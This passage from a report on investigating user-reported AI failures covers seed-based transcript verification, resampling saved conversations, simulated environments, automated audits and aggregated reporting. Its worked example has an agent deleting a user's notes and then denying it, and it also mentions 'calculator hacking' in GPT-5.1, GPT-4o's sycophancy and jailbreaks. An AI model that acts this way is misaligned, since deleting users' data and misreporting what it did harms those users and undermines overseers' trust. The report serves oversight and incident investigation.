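Privacy rules can also stop staff from reading a record that exists, as Willison (2025) notes of Anthropic's investigation into its server faults. A box on the reporting form where users give permission would help staff read the reported conversation without opening anyone else's chats. The conversation may still contain other people's details, so staff should read only what they need.

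### Checking a transcript without a record

If the developer has no record, the user's copy is the only evidence. A screenshot proves little, because anyone can edit a web page in their browser before taking one. But the wording of the output may offer clues about which model wrote it.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a classifier that, given a full chat response, identified which of five models wrote it with 97% accuracy. Such a classifier might expose a fake written with a different chatbot, but it wouldn't catch a user who asked the same model to write a threat and pasted the result into another conversation.

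*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a much stricter check that uses the original random seed. Many services sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. A verifier who has the model, the full context, the settings and the seed can repeat that calculation for every token in a transcript. The verifier reads the existing text rather than generating new text, so one early difference doesn't change everything after it.

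Suppose the agent in the deletion case runs at temperature 1. The scores below are the logarithms of the three folders' probabilities (98%, 1.5% and 0.5%), and the seed determines the random numbers.

| Next token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cache" | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| "notes" | −4.20 | 1.00 | −3.20 |
| "home" | −5.30 | 0.50 | −4.80 |

The verifier's copy chooses "cache". If the transcript has "notes" instead, the gap between the two totals is

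0.08 − (−3.20) = 3.28

Rounding errors are normally much smaller than that, so someone has probably changed the word. If the random number for "notes" had been 5, its total would have been 0.80, and a transcript containing "notes" would have passed.

Without the seed, the verifier could learn only that "notes" had a probability of about 1.5%. That wouldn't help settle the dispute, because any true report of a rare failure contains something improbable.

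Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on three open models. On the two smaller ones, it could detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed copy of the model using 100 to 500 tokens, with a false positive rate of 1%. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, when the legitimate set-ups included different GPUs, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

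If most users are honest, a 1% false positive rate is too high for a check that automatically rejects reports. Among 1,000 genuine transcripts and ten forgeries, the check would flag about ten of the genuine ones. Even if it caught every forgery, about half of the flagged transcripts would be genuine.

The tests also weren't designed to detect forged transcripts. They averaged the gaps over many tokens, which suits detecting a fault that affects a whole service. If a forger changed one word near the end of a genuine 3,000-token transcript, a gap of 3.28 would raise the average by only about 0.001. The verifier would have to look for single large gaps instead.

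For most commercial models, only the developer has the weights needed to run this check, and a developer that has kept the seed will often have kept the conversation too. The method could be most useful to a company that wants to delete conversations quickly. The company could keep each request's seed and settings, then use them to check a copy the user saved. No developer is known to do this.

### Resampling from the saved conversation

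With a complete record, the developer can also measure how often the failure recurs. An employee restores the snapshot, the system prompt, the memory and the first 59 turns, then samples the last turn 200 times at the live service's temperature. If the agent deletes the notes in four runs, the employee should report a rate of 2% (4 of 200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%, and state that every run started after turn 59.

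The employee can then restart from earlier points to find where the risk of deletion rises. In this example, three choices led up to the deletion, each with a probability of 0.3: moving the notes to "scratch" at turn 12, calling that folder temporary at turn 30, and proposing the cleanup at turn 48.

| Restart point | Chance that the agent proposes the cleanup | Chance that it deletes the notes |
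|---|---|---|
| Before turn 12 | 2.7% | 0.054% |
| Before turn 30 | 9% | 0.18% |
| Before turn 48 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Before turn 60 | Already proposed | 2% |

The deletion rates are so low that the employee would need about 1,000 runs from each point to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 0.6% and 2%. Counting the cleanup proposals is easier. In 200 runs from each of the first three points, the employee should see about five, 18 and 60 proposals, respectively. An engineer could then investigate why the agent called the folder temporary.

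Runs that cover several turns need a person or another model to play the user. The employee can avoid this by resampling one reply at a time. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies repeated resampling to individual sentences in a model's reasoning.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company resamples from saved conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, and has used this to find blind spots in its tests and inform release decisions. OpenAI doesn't describe using resampling to investigate individual complaints, but the same software could probably do that too.

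Even with the right model and conversation, resampling can give the wrong rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured this error by having GPT-5.4 resample its own conversations and comparing the results with its behavior in live use. If the test set-up had matched the live service exactly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, rather than 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch came mainly from sampling through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. A triage team that uses its own test software could underestimate a failure's rate in the same way.

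### Files and websites that have changed

An agent's failure may also depend on files that no longer exist. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a set-up in which each run gets its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) restored to the same saved state, so nothing the agent does in one run can affect another. Restoring the same state in the deletion case would require a backup of the project folder from just before the last turn.

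The employee should also check that the restored copy behaves like the original. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of systems that monitor robots, the researchers switch off random disturbances and require the restored run to repeat the original before they interpret any results. For the deletion case, the employee could run the agent's recorded commands in the restored folder and compare the output with the record. If the file dates differ, the employee should fix the copy before counting deletions.

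When there are only a few runs, *RESCUE* uses a cautious lower estimate instead of the raw success rate. If the agent deleted the notes in one of five runs, the raw rate would be 20%, but a lower limit of this type, at 95% confidence, would be about 4%. This guards against reading too much into a single run that succeeded by chance. A triage team should also report the upper limit, or it may dismiss failures that it has barely tested.

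Nobody can return a live website to last month's state, so the developer may have to simulate it. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees. A second language model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so the agent couldn't damage live systems. The researchers then showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked wrong only 11.6% of the time.

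The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that identical commands could return identical results
- the code as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet added to version control
- a database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the other model mistook the simulated session for a real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. The original session helps less when the agent takes a very different path in the rerun. A realistic result can also be wrong in a way that matters. For example, if the simulator invents a list of files that leaves out the notes, the agent has no notes to delete.

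### Searching for similar failures

If the exact conversation is unavailable, a developer can search for related inputs that produce the same kind of failure, for example with an automated audit. Typically, one model writes scenarios and plays the user, and another reads the target model's responses and flags misbehavior. The developer can then revise the most promising scenarios and run them again.

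OpenAI's researchers found that an automated audit of resampled conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out in 2025. This is encouraging, but they already knew about the behavior, and it was fairly common. A test built to provoke a similar failure can also make a rare behavior frequent, as Anthropic's reconstruction of its cybersecurity incidents did. Engineers can use such a test to check a repair, even if the original failure almost never recurs.

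Failure rates from these searches don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic warns that it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored details to the models it was testing. If one model fails less often than another, the search may have missed the version of the scenario most likely to make that model fail. Anthropic also asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

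Finding a similar failure doesn't prove that the original report was true. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent deleted the user's notes. A long search would find some way to make the agent delete a wrong folder 90% of the time if the report is true, and 60% of the time if it is false, because agents that can delete files can often be led into mistakes. A successful search raises the probability that the report is true to only

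0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

An unsuccessful search would lower it to 20%. These figures are invented, but in general, the easier a similar failure is to find, the less evidence it provides about the reported one. The two failures may also have different causes, so a fix that passes the new test could leave the original fault in place.

A developer can also look for a cause in the software around the model. Finding one can show that a complaint is plausible without any reruns. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, it had two models review the code changes responsible. Claude Opus 4.7, when given enough of the surrounding code, found the bug that deleted the agent's older reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic already knew which changes to examine, so this was easier than finding an unknown bug.

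### Combining reports and searching logs

Several weak reports can be convincing together. If each report of a chatbot's threat has an independent 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one of ten is true is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

But reports often aren't independent. After a screenshot goes viral, people may copy it or reinterpret their own experiences to match. Ten reports from before the story spread are stronger evidence than ten from the day after, especially if they share an odd detail that nobody had published.

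*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find which users a problem affects most, by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. For example, if 5% of agent sessions run without a sandbox but 40% of deletion reports come from those sessions, they are overrepresented by a factor of eight. If they produce at most twice the average number of reports per deletion, their risk of deletion is at least four times the average (8/2).

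The test checks the total after each new report, with a threshold that allows for repeated checking and for the number of groups. The researchers tried it on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Different versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they haven't tested the method on reports about chatbots. The test would also mislead a developer if publicity made one group much more likely to complain.

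A reporting system for AI could use the same approach. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting individual reports about one system over time and deciding in advance what pattern would lead to action. They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Social media partly served this purpose when GPT-4o became sycophantic, but they point out that many serious flaws are less likely to go viral.

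Combined complaints can also justify broader testing. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words. It had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. InfoQ reports that broader tests during the later investigation showed a 3% drop in quality on two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

Log searches can find failures that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, work out whether ChatGPT had caused it, and group similar cases. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in those conversations as in others. In one, the user gave ambiguous instructions, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their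 data. The fault was hard to detect until the user complained to ChatGPT.

Sheahan reports that the method also found some failures that users didn't seem to notice. It would probably still miss many, because a user who believes a false answer may leave happy. In the deletion case, a user who accepted the agent's denial might thank it and close the session. Searching for delete commands would be a better way to find that failure.

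### Acceptance rules without a fixed threshold

A developer could decide which failures to investigate first by estimating

expected harm = recurrence rate × exposure × severity

Exposure is the number of times people reach the conditions in which the rate applies. Suppose people ask an agent to tidy a folder in 100,000 sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 reaches a state like the user's. That gives 100 exposures a day and, at a 2% rate, two deletions. A jailbreak that people try 1,000 times a day and that works 60% of the time succeeds 600 times. If losing a folder of notes is 1,000 times as bad as one successful jailbreak, the deletions score 2,000 and the jailbreak 600, but only the jailbreak would meet a 50% threshold.

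The result depends heavily on the estimates. Across the confidence interval of 0.5% to 5%, the deletions could score from 500 to 5,000. If a deletion were only 100 times as bad as a jailbreak, the jailbreak would come first. A developer should therefore publish its severity scale and give the score as a range. For a prompt injection, past use also predicts exposure poorly, because an attacker can choose how many people see the planted text.

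Many reports won't have a rate. If an employee finds the original exchange, the developer could give the report a provisional status such as "confirmed once, rate unknown". The employee would then keep the report open, compare it with new complaints, and rerun the saved conversation when a new model comes out. Reports without a record of the exchange could stay on file as unconfirmed. They would still count toward a pattern, but engineers wouldn't have to investigate each one.

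The reporting form would need to collect what each method uses:

| Field | What the developer uses it for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID or link, and the time | Finding the original exchange | The product |
| Permission to read and rerun the conversation | Giving staff access | The user |
| Model version, product, settings and any seed | Restoring the conditions or checking a transcript | The product |
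| Custom instructions, memory and connected apps | Restoring the context and checking for a set-up | The product, with permission |
| Earlier copies of files, and command results | Restoring what the agent worked on | The user or the agent software |
| Number of runs and failures, and any changes between runs | Estimating the rate | The user |
| Exact words or command that went wrong | Matching the report with others | The user |
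| Actual or possible harm | Judging severity | The user |

Most people could fill in their part in a few minutes if the product supplied the rest. Only the description of what went wrong should be required, because requiring an ID or a backup would exclude people who have neither.

It makes sense to start with the lookup, which takes a few minutes and can stop a false report before anyone starts reruns. Resampling the deletion case 200 times at a minute each would take more than three hours of computing, though the runs can happen in parallel. A search for similar failures could take much more computing, and is easier to justify when the harm is severe or several reports match.

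People could try to game any of these rules. Someone could create a hostile persona and report what it wrote, but the stored context would include the persona's instructions. Someone could run a prompt thousands of times and submit the one bad response, but the account's history would show the other attempts. Fake accounts are a bigger threat to combined reports, so reviewers should count separate stored conversations rather than submitted forms. Paying for provisional reports would encourage people to mass-produce single bad outputs, as the small awards at DEF CON did. A developer could instead give provisional reports a status and a reply but no payment.

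Keeping every conversation for years would make more reports checkable, but it would expose everyone's chats for the sake of a few complaints. It would be better to preserve a conversation when the user presses the report button. Apart from employee coding sessions, OpenAI's resampling study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These limits are reasonable for research, but they would have excluded a customer's agent session like the one in the deletion case. To investigate such a session, OpenAI would need the customer to report it and give permission.

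No major developer is known to publish an acceptance rule for model behavior based on rate, exposure and severity, or to offer a provisional status for failures it has confirmed only once.
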